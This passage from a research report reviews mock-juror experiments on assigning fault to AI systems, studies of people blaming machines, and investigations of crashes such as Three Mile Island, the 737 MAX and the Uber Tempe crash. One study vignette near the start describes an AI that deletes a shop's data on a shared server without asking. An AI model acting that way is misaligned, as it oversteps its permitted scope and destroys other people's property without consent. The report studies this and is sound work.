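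- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers. The publisher cancels the book.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website on a server that he shares with an electronics shop. The AI deletes the shop's data without asking.

In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and participants divided the fault again among the other three. In the third phase, participants learned the legal rules for determining payments based on fault, then divided the fault a final time while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

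In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in 97 of the 389 records that passed the attention checks. About three-quarters of those 97 came from the manuscript and data-loss cases, where the AI had plainly contributed to the harm. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI a smaller share because its behaviour depended on what the company had taught it.

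Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases in which the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim or the user instead of the company. They found leakage in either 73% or 27% of the records in which participants had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it. Three participants who judged the manuscript case show why the figures differ so much. All three first assigned 10% of the blame to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI.

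The first participant moved the AI's whole 15% to the company, so none of it leaked to the author or editor. The second assigned 12% to the author, 47% to the company and 41% to the editor. If the company should have absorbed all 15 points, 8 of them leaked. But this participant had only scaled up the original shares to fill the gap (the company's original 40 points are 47% of the 85 that had gone to people and companies), so by a proportional standard nothing leaked. The third assigned 25% to the author, 30% to the company and 45% to the editor. Fault leaked by either standard, and the company had less of it than before the AI was removed.

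Leakage appeared in 71 of 97 records by the absolute standard and in 26 of 95 by the proportional standard. For the proportional count, the researchers dropped two records in which the AI had received all the fault. Both counts ignore very small changes.

The law offers support for each standard. An employer is generally liable for an employee's whole share of fault. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, for example, the jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two shares to make 64%. If an AI system is like an employee, the company should bear the system's whole share. The proportional standard follows the usual American practice when a defendant is bankrupt or immune from suit, which is to divide that defendant's share among the others in proportion to their fault. The comparison to an employee seems closer, since a company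 chooses and controls its AI system but has no such control over a bankrupt co-defendant.

Even so, the 73% figure probably overstates the problem. In the kidnapping and diet cases, the evidence did not show that the AI had caused the loss, so a juror who moved the AI's share to the user or victim may have been correcting a mistake. The experiment also had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some jurors may have simply changed their minds.

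### From percentages to dollars

How the division of fault affects the victim depends partly on whether a state deducts the victim's share of fault (comparative negligence) or bars the claim because of it (contributory negligence). Under a separate rule, proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim bears the loss if one defendant cannot pay.

| Final division (author / company / editor) | Comparative negligence, both can pay | Comparative negligence, editor cannot pay | Contributory negligence |
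|---|---|---|---|
| First participant: 10 / 55 / 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $0 |
| Second participant: 12 / 47 / 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $0 |
| Third participant: 25 / 30 / 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

Leakage makes no difference in the last column because the author was already 10% at fault. If a juror had started with the author at 0% fault, a leak of one percentage point would have cost the author the full $100,000.

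Under joint and several liability, any defendant at fault can owe the victim's whole award, which protects the victim if another defendant cannot pay. The company would therefore have to pay $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000 in the three examples, even if the editor could pay nothing. Some states apply this rule only to a defendant with most of the fault. With a 51% threshold and an editor who could pay nothing, the author would still receive $90,000 under the first participant's division but only $47,000 under the second's, which gave the company eight percentage points less of the fault.

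Few jurors who saw these thresholds on the calculator adjusted their findings to get the result they wanted. Among participants who learned a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 records crossed it in the third phase, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only rules without one. None of the four threshold rules had a reliable effect by itself, although together they moved about 4% more records to the side that favoured the victim.

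None of the participants who crossed the threshold and gave a reason acknowledged the rule or how their change would affect the victim's compensation. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, and repeated their previous explanation almost word for word. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% after assuming that it had given assurances about data safety, which the case did not mention.

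Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to invent fault just to make a company pay. Their proposal would help victims when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay. It would not help in the 23 records, about a quarter of those in which the AI was blamed, where blame shifted only to the victim.

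### Operators who take over from a machine

Most participants in that experiment never blamed the AI. Jurors may be even less inclined to blame it when a person was at the controls at the end, according to a series of small experiments in Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022). The experiments examined handoffs, in which an automated system passes control, or a decision, to a person. Studies that Avery reviews suggest that a distracted driver needs more than five seconds to regain proper control of a car, and up to forty in some conditions.

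Thirty jury-eligible Americans each read 16 reports of crashes in which the AI had told the driver to take over. The reports varied in how often the driver normally took control, how difficult the situation was, and how much time passed between the handoff and the crash. Participants marked who was at fault on a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI". The average rating was 12.5, and no report's average reached 28.

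Avery tested whether participants had spared the AI because they blamed its makers instead. Avery put the developers at the far end of the scale for one new group of 30 and the company there for another. The averages were 12.5 and 15.4, so the makers received about as little blame as the AI. Another 35 people answered separate questions about fault, blame, legal liability, factual cause and proximate cause (the legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability). Their answers hardly differed between terms, which suggests that jurors may not distinguish cause from fault without help.

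Avery concludes that jurors blame operators even when the handoff has left those operators unable to meet a reasonable standard of care. The driving experiments support this only in part. In some reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, so blaming the driver makes sense. The crashes that came moments after a handoff are better evidence, but participants did not know how long a person needs to recover control, and their ratings could reflect that gap in knowledge rather than a settled prejudice against people.

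In a second set of experiments, which used a better comparison, an adviser recommends bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual, and the judge agrees. The defendant cannot pay and stays in jail until the charges are dismissed. Auditors later suspect racial bias. The adviser was an AI for half of the 130 participants and a human expert with the same record for the other half. Participants put more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was an AI, although the judge made the same decision in both versions. On a scale where 0 put the fault on the judge and 50 meant equal fault, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human.

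Avery argues that people look for someone capable of moral judgement when assigning fault. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18. Parties with higher ratings tended to receive more fault, but the relationship was weak. Nguyen and colleagues also found that participants' beliefs about whether everyday AI systems can plan or feel hardly predicted how much fault they gave the AI in the lawsuits.

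Information had a clearer effect. Avery repeated the bail story with 80 new participants and told half of them about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. The average rose from 38.3 to 49.4, almost equal fault. The added text said explicitly that handoffs set people up to fail, so some participants may have given the answer it implied. In court, the company's lawyers would contest that statement. Still, the result is a reason for a defence lawyer to call an expert on human attention.

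### Doctors who disagree with an AI

Medical experiments examine a different risk for the human, which arises when the machine was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

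| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient's side |
|---|---|
| No AI in the case | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew its error rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the proportion of the AI's "nothing found" results that are wrong. Telling jurors this rate reduced the radiologist's liability by about 17 percentage points. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks that people tend to assume AI is always right and become more sympathetic to doctors once they learn otherwise. Jurors who know that the AI sometimes misses a bleed may also see its miss as a sign that this bleed was hard to spot.

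*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment with 282 participants, varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. About 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault after one reading and 53% after two, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The patient received the same wrong diagnosis either way, so participants were apparently judging the radiologist's care as well as the result. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

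In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied treatment rather than diagnosis. In their scenario, a chemotherapy dose harmed a cancer patient. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

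The 1,202 American participants rated a doctor's choice of treatment as more reasonable when the AI had agreed with it. A doctor who chose the unusual dose received an average of 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the AI had advised against it. For the standard dose, the averages were 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 without it. All these averages were above the middle of the scale, so participants considered the doctor fairly reasonable whatever the AI advised. The 248 German doctors in the experiment also judged the unusual dose more favourably when the AI had recommended it, which matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The 1,358 German laypeople's ratings of the unusual dose did not differ reliably with the AI's advice.

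This result is compatible with Avery's bail experiment, where a judge who followed an AI took most of the fault, because the two experiments make different comparisons. A person who follows a machine's advice may look more reasonable than one who rejects it and still receive more of the fault than someone who followed the same advice from a human.

### Who gains when jurors blame the machine

Blaming an AI sometimes shields its maker from fault. The leakage experiment measured this by two standards. Under the absolute standard, the company should take all of the AI's share of fault; under the proportional standard, the three remaining parties should keep their proportions. Among the records that blamed the AI, the company escaped part of the AI's share in most by the absolute standard and in about a quarter by the proportional one. The victim's share rose less often, in 40 of 97 records by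 the absolute standard and 13 of 95 by the proportional one. Those are about 10% and 3% of all 389 usable records, which include those that didn't blame the AI.

Some of this blame was not scapegoating. The AI in the data-loss case did delete the files, and a juror who assigned it 20% of the blame may have judged its causal role fairly. If there was an injustice, it came later, when the juror had to assign that share to a legal person and did not choose the company.

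Avery's results suggest a more direct way for a maker to escape blame. Participants blamed the driver so heavily that little blame was left for the machine. Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone. The medical experiments cannot show whether the AI's maker benefits, because jurors judged only the doctor.

### Mock jurors and real juries

All of these participants judged short written cases alone. They heard no lawyers or cross-examination of experts, and did not deliberate with other jurors. Avery notes that discussion can make a group's initial opinion more extreme, which would be worse for operators, but that research on juries is inconsistent. Discussion could also correct errors, for instance if one juror pointed out that the company had written the software.

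The samples also limit the findings. Avery's driving experiments used about 30 people each. Nguyen and colleagues required participants to pass a test on arithmetic and legal concepts, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Real jurors might understand the rules less well than the participants did, or better if a judge explained them.

Real verdicts could show how jurors divide fault between a person and a company after weeks of contested evidence, as a Florida jury did between a driver and Tesla over a fatal crash in Key Largo. They may also reveal behaviour that surveys miss. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue's analysis of actual verdicts, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where that would bar the claim. Other differences between states may explain this, but real jurors may be more willing than survey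 participants to adjust their findings to help an injured person, because they have met that person.

Real verdicts are also limited evidence of how jurors divide fault, because many disputes settle before a jury decides them and those that reach trial may be unusual. Verdict forms cannot record how much fault jurors would have given the machine had it been listed. Researchers could ask jurors after the trial, or run mock trials in which whole juries hear both sides and deliberate, with the machine listed on the form for only some juries.

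## Experiments in which people explain their own failures with a machine

Unlike onlookers and mock jurors, the driver in the invented crash at dusk could lose a licence or a lot of money, and so has a motive to blame the car. Psychologists have long described a self-serving bias, in which people take credit for success and blame other people or circumstances for failure. If people show this bias with machines too, investigators should be wary of what operators say about the machines. To test this, experimenters need participants who have failed alongside a machine, or who at least imagine that they have. They also need a comparison with a human partner, because people may blame any partner, human or machine.

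### Early experiments with computers and software helpers

In *Are Computers Scapegoats*, Moon and Nass (1998) studied 80 people who worked with a computer. They varied how closely the computer's "personality" matched the user's, how much control the user had, and whether the outcome was good or bad. After a bad outcome, people whose computer had a similar personality blamed it less, and themselves more, than people whose computer had a dissimilar one. After a good outcome, they gave the computer more of the credit. People with more control attributed the outcome more to themselves, whether it was good or bad.

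This experiment mainly compared two kinds of computer, so it does not show that people blame a computer more than they would blame a human partner, although later researchers have cited it as evidence that people blame technology for their mistakes. The finding about control does not show self-serving behavior either, because it is fair for a person who had more control over a failure to accept more of the blame.

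*Attributions of responsibility toward computing technology* reports a laboratory experiment in which 391 people worked with either a traditional interface or one with more social cues. Those who used the more social interface held the computer more responsible for how the work went and how it turned out.

In *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, Serenko and Cocosila (2004) studied the animated assistants in Microsoft Office, which helped users search the help menu and also offered unrequested tips. Thirty students read four short stories, one success and one failure for each kind of help, and rated how far the cause lay in themselves or elsewhere. Serenko and Cocosila concluded that people blame themselves when a help search fails and the assistant when its unrequested advice is wrong. This conclusion rests on two small differences between the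 ratings for success and failure, neither of them statistically significant, though it is plausible because the user starts a search and the assistant starts a tip.

Serenko's larger experiment, *Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007), involved 202 Office users. They did not consistently credit themselves with successes and blame the software assistant for failures, but they did blame it more for failures when it was more autonomous. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) studied how a robot's autonomy and transparency affect whom people blame.

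### People who failed at a real task

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a navigation app, which the researchers introduced as an intelligent teammate. When the students returned, the researchers told each of them, at random, that they had come either first or 68th out of 74 players, so neither the student nor the app had caused the result.

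The students who "lost" did not attribute significantly more to the app than those who "won". They reported having somewhat less control over the game, but this difference was also not quite statistically significant. An experiment with 31 people could easily miss a moderate effect. The questions also measured blame poorly, because students rated whether the app had "deliberately acted in the given way", and a person can blame an app for bad directions without thinking it gave them on purpose.

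Vilaza and colleagues (2014) found a clearer self-serving pattern using a computer game, as described in *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023). A player and a machine agent jointly steered a ball around obstacles towards a target. Players blamed the machine when they lost and took the credit when they won.

Hsiung and colleagues studied blame between human partners, using a different task. Fifty-five participants each carried a weighted box along a set path with another person, and the task ended badly. Those who had met no surprise on the way tended to blame themselves, while those who had met one blamed themselves, their partner and the surprise about equally. The researchers had expected participants to blame their partners. People do not always blame a human partner either, so researchers who find them blaming a machine cannot assume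 they would have blamed a person just as much.

Hsiung and colleagues also describe a field observation in a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. When the robot behaved inexplicably or made errors, nurses blamed co-workers rather than the robot, believing that someone had done something to disturb it.

The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie miscounted the items people found in a scavenger hunt and denied them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with the robot, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews, 65% said it was at least partly to blame. Losing the prize may have influenced their answers, but the robot had in fact made the mistake.

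### Imagined failures with an AI

Most recent experiments ask people to imagine the failure. In Dong and Bocian (2024), *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, 391 Americans read about a self-driving Tesla that hit a pedestrian after its owner chose an "Assertive" setting. Half imagined that they were the owner, and half read about an owner called Alex. Participants rated the owner on a scale from -50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50. Those who imagined being the owner judged themselves slightly more leniently than the others judged Alex, with an average of -32.6 compared with -36.0. They also attributed slightly more agency to the car.

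The second study, with 587 people, found a larger difference. The person in the story had $10 to share with a stranger and kept $8, after an AI adviser called Delphi described that split as either ethical or unethical.

| Delphi's view of the split | Rating of oneself | Rating of another person |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | -11.6 | -20.8 |
| Unethical | -18.2 | -12.9 |

Participants were about nine points more lenient towards themselves when the AI had approved the selfish choice, and about five points harsher when the AI had condemned it. The AI's approval seems to have served as an excuse. A human adviser's approval might have worked just as well, but the study did not include one for comparison.

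In other experiments, people took most of the responsibility themselves. Du, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *My Fault, Not AI's Fault*, asked 466 participants about successes and failures at work with generative AI. In both cases, participants held themselves mainly accountable but assigned some accountability to others. Carro and Lagnado cite a contrary result from Brailsford and colleagues (2025), whose participants tended to give the AI greater responsibility in everyday collaboration.

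### Is a machine blamed more than a human partner?

Two of the experiments with imagined failures compared an AI with a human in the same role, with opposite results. In *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019), participants imagined going to a shop to buy a particular phone, buying a different one on the advice of either a shop clerk or an algorithm-based website, and regretting it. On a ten-point scale, they rated their own responsibility for the choice at an average of 8.4 after the clerk's advice and 6.6 after the website's. When they answered again for a point a year later in the story, the averages were 8.1 and 6.4.

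This pattern would fit people scapegoating the machine, but the evidence is weak. The researchers kept only 38 of their 85 participants after removing incomplete, inconsistent and slow responses, and only the later of the two differences was statistically significant. They found no reliable difference in guilt, regret or disappointment. People may also feel more foolish for trusting a clerk than a machine, because the clerk might have had a reason to sell that phone.

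*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a team of either two people or a person and an AI that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not reveal which member had caused the mistake. In all three studies that asked participants to imagine being on the team, they took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person, by 7 points out of 100 in one study and about 10 in the other two.

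In the last study, some participants judged another person in the same position. Comparing these judgments with self-judgments can test the actor-observer asymmetry, the tendency to explain one's own failures by circumstances and other people's failures by personal faults.

| Human team member judged | Responsibility with an AI teammate | Responsibility with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |
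| Another person | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Participants judged themselves more leniently than they judged others, by a similar amount with an AI teammate (8.5 points) and a human one (9.8 points). They also held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, whether they were judging themselves or someone else.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy: people see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they attribute the decision to the human. Their tests did not support the explanations that people were reacting to a threat to their self-worth or that they thought the AI had less of a mind. Perceived autonomy also fits the early experiments, in which people took more responsibility when they had more control and blamed software more when it was more autonomous. An operator who blames a highly autonomous machine may therefore be applying the ordinary rule that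 more control means more responsibility, which is sometimes correct.

These studies also have limits. The researchers did not preregister them, and all four involved bank loans. A real loan officer who faced dismissal might answer differently.

*New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024) summarizes research by Coutts, Gerhards and Murad on self-serving attribution in teams. Murad says that overconfidence seems to be less of a problem when employees work with a robot or an AI tool, because employees then use feedback better to learn about their own abilities. This, too, suggests that a human partner may be at least as convenient to blame as a machine.

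### Honest mistakes and excuses

An operator who wrongly blames a machine may believe the accusation. The driver in the invented crash remembers turning the wheel but may not know how long they were looking at the centre screen. From that memory alone, the driver could honestly conclude that the car was at fault. Another driver might know how long they had looked away and blame the car to avoid prosecution. Both would give the police the same account, but an investigator has more reason to doubt the second driver's other statements.

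An experiment could separate excuses from honest mistakes. Researchers could plant a fault in a driving simulator in half the runs, so that they knew the true cause of each failure. They could promise some participants that their answers would stay private and tell others that an employer or insurer would read them. If participants blamed a working machine more when they expected an employer or insurer to read their answers, the extra blame would probably be an excuse.

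Researchers can also test whether blame is sincere by paying participants for identifying the true cause. Blame that persists when it costs the participant money is more likely to be sincere. The test is imperfect because payment may both discourage excuses and correct honest mistakes by making people think harder.

None of the experiments described above combines a known cause, a motive to make excuses and a reward for judging the machine accurately. The treasure hunt had a known cause, but its players had little reason to make excuses. Robovie's miscount cost people money, but they earned nothing for judging the robot accurately. Participants who imagined a failure had done nothing they needed to hide. *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?* (Li, Cui and Hsieh, 2024) presents a simulated self-driving car for studying self-serving bias in people who actually use the automation. Researchers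 could also plant faults in this simulation.

An excuse also works only if other people accept it. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, tested this with participants who were onlookers rather than operators. They judged AI systems that had, for example, shown violent videos to a small child. In two of the three studies, Joo gave some participants a version of the AI with a human name and hobbies. These participants blamed the AI more than those given a plain description did.

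Whether the company benefited depended on the form of the question. When blame had to add up to 100%, the company's share was lower among participants who saw more of a mind in the AI or read the humanlike description. When participants rated each party separately, the company's blame did not fall. Even the first result was statistically fragile, because the experiment that tested it had 101 participants and used a lenient one-sided test. The AI also received less blame than the human parties throughout. Giving software a human name such as "Tony" may deflect some blame from a company, but these results do not suggest that it could deflect most of the blame.

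### How far the evidence supports scapegoating by operators

Some people shift blame to a machine after a failure, as the players of the ball game did, but the evidence does not establish this as a general tendency. Several experiments found that people mainly blamed themselves. Where Dong and Bocian found that people were lenient towards themselves, the effect ranged from about three to nine points on a 100-point scale. Nyilasy and colleagues, who made the best comparison with a human partner, found that people shifted less blame to an AI than to a person. The opposite result comes from a study of 38 people that involved a disappointing phone.

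These experiments provide little evidence about serious accidents, where investigators need it most. Few participants had caused any harm, and none had injured someone or faced prosecution. Serious consequences could make people more defensive, or guilt could lead them to accept too much blame. Some drivers in real crashes have blamed their cars, but these cases cannot show how common this is without a count of the drivers who did not.

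### What an operator's interview can supply

Interviewing an operator is most useful for learning facts that no machine recorded. The log of the invented crash may show that the system was on four seconds before impact, but only the driver can say whether they knew it was on, how they expected it to respond to a pedestrian, and whether they understood any warning. These answers may explain an action that looks careless in the log. They are also relevant to what the driver could have foreseen.

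An investigator can check both observations in the driver's statement that "the car was driving and failed to brake" against the log and video. The statement does not establish why the car failed to brake, because the driver could not observe the detection software. The nurses' accusations had the same weakness if nobody had seen a colleague disturb the robot.

An admission of fault also needs checking. Participants in the bank-loan studies accepted a good deal of responsibility for a mistake that nothing in the story showed they had made. A driver who says "I should have been watching" may be right that it was their duty to watch, but may still have had too little time to prevent the crash. If investigators treat the driver's inattention as the cause, they may never examine why the car did not slow down.

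No experiment shows how much an investigator should discount an operator's account. An investigator who automatically disbelieved operators would reject true reports of machine failure as well as excuses.

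## Accident investigations in which the first person or machine blamed was the wrong one

Unlike most of the experiments, investigations of actual accidents involve serious harm, people with a great deal to lose, and a later finding to compare with the first account. In some well-known accidents, people first blamed the operator, and investigators later found that the system had misled the operator or made the error likely. In others, a driver or the police blamed the machine, but the evidence then pointed to the driver. Some of the first accounts were false, as when police near Spring, Texas, declared that nobody had been driving a crashed car. Others were true but incomplete. The operators at Three Mile Island did make errors, but early reports left out most of the reasons for them.

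### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

On 28 March 1979, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off water that the plant needed to carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure but stuck open, letting cooling water drain out. The backup supply failed too, because someone had left its valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators thought the system held too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

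Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it "primarily on human error", as Elish recounts. Later evidence showed that the operators had lacked important information. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. No instrument showed that the backup valves were closed. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

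The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, described these problems as systemic and recommended designing controls better for the people who use them. But its report also said that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The commission had evidence that the failures went beyond one night shift. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. Because two crews made the same mistake with the same kind of equipment, the equipment or the training is a more likely explanation than the character of either crew.

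In 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to Alternate Law, which removed its stall protection. One pilot pulled the nose up, which caused a stall, and kept pulling. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing 228 people.

Until searchers recovered the flight recorders from Air France Flight 447 in 2011, investigators had little evidence except the aircraft's automatic messages, which pointed to the speed sensors. The recorders shifted attention to the pilots. In 2012, France's air accident investigator, the BEA, concluded that ice in the sensors had started the sequence and that the crew's responses had ultimately led to the crash. It also cited training and the feedback the aircraft gave the pilots. For example, at the most extreme angles, the computer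 rejected its own readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, which could make the correction seem like a mistake. Neither pilot could feel the other's control inputs.

American news reports of the BEA's findings led with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", according to Elish. CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. In this case, the one-sided account came after the official report and drew on it selectively.

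Elish argues that coverage of both accidents treated the operators' errors as the whole explanation. She accepts that the plant operators made the meltdown worse and that the pilots should have known how to recover from the stall. A few headlines illustrate her argument well, but they cannot show how most newspapers covered the accidents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an automated system created the emergency that the pilots failed to handle. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On each flight, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, pushed the nose down and did so again after the pilots countered it. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

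After the first crash, Boeing stressed that an existing procedure would have dealt with the problem and that the crew on the aircraft's previous flight had used it successfully. This was accurate, but the earlier crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Some American politicians and commentators also questioned the training of foreign pilots. At a congressional hearing in May 2019, Representative Sam Graves said that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

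The second crash did the most to change the official view. Satellite tracking and wreckage showed that the Ethiopian aircraft had behaved much like the Indonesian one, and the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model three days after the crash. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS because Boeing and the regulator had issued instructions after the first crash. As instructed, they switched off the electric motor through which MCAS moved the tail, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to easily adjust the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

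Indonesia's final report on the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. They included Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's own handling of the emergency. The NTSB, which took part because Boeing is an American company, found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS without the many other alarms that a failed sensor would set off, so the pilots in the tests faced an easier emergency than the Lion Air crew did.

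Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 attributed the second crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed about the software but objected that the report covered the crew's actions too briefly. The crew had left the engines at high thrust and had not fully used the electric trim switches. An official report can therefore leave out part of the human contribution as well as part of the machine's. The Ethiopian government owned the airline and the US government had certified the aircraft, so both had an interest in the result, and the flight data are better evidence than either side's emphasis.

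### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to supervise the system. Elish notes that within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

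Video from the car made the road look very dark, which seemed to support Vasquez's statement that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". But NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that investigators who visited at night found enough street lighting to see someone crossing. The car's data also showed that it had detected Herzberg long before the impact.

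| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would have a clear view of her |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
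| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer left |

The system kept changing its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time, it treated her as a new object and discarded her previous positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers had reported people doing so.

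When the system finally recognised the emergency, its design left hard braking to the human. Uber had built in the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. It had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

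The investigators also examined whether Vasquez could have prevented the crash. They calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. Vasquez told them she had been using the tablet that controlled the system, but its data showed no such activity, and records showed that her phone had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading work messages on a second phone while the programme played on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

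The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause and listed five contributing factors, but the criminal case was much narrower.

| Party | What the NTSB listed | What happened to the party |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Distraction by her phone (probable cause) | Charged with negligent homicide; pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' supervised probation |
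| Uber | Poor risk assessment, poor oversight of safety drivers, and no adequate measures against complacency | Prosecutor declined to bring charges; company settled with Herzberg's family |
| Herzberg | Crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | Died in the crash |
| Arizona's transport department | Insufficient oversight of testing | NTSB recommended that the state require safety plans before testing |

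In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but asked the police to investigate Vasquez further, according to Fortune (2019). At her sentencing in July 2023, another prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". The defence replied that Uber had removed the second employee who used to ride in the car, and that an accident was only a matter of time.

The NTSB found that Uber had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars about five months before the crash, and that its supervisors rarely watched the cabin videos that would have shown safety drivers using their phones. The NTSB's report describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. Vasquez, the safety driver, had completed the same route 73 times, according to a separate statement by Bruce Landsberg,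 the board's vice chairman.

Vasquez had the authority and probably the time to brake, so she was not an innocent person blamed in the machine's place. But she was the only party to face a criminal penalty for a crash to which several had contributed. This does not prove that prosecutors were biased, because a criminal case must establish that a particular defendant committed a particular offence, which is easier to do for a person watching a phone than for a company with weak safety procedures. Still, anyone who learned about the crash only from the court case would miss most of what the NTSB found.

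### The empty driver's seat in Spring, Texas

In April 2021, police found two dead men in a burnt-out Tesla near Spring, Texas, one in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. From the positions of the bodies, they wrongly concluded that nobody had been driving. A local constable said the authorities were certain of this, according to Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021). Many people inferred that the men had trusted the car's Autopilot system to drive.

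The fire destroyed the car's main data storage, so investigators had to use other evidence. In May, the NTSB (2021) reported that the owner's home security cameras had filmed him getting into the driver's seat and his passenger getting in beside him. The car then travelled only about 550 feet before leaving the road. Tests with a similar car showed that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was not available on that street, which had no lane lines.

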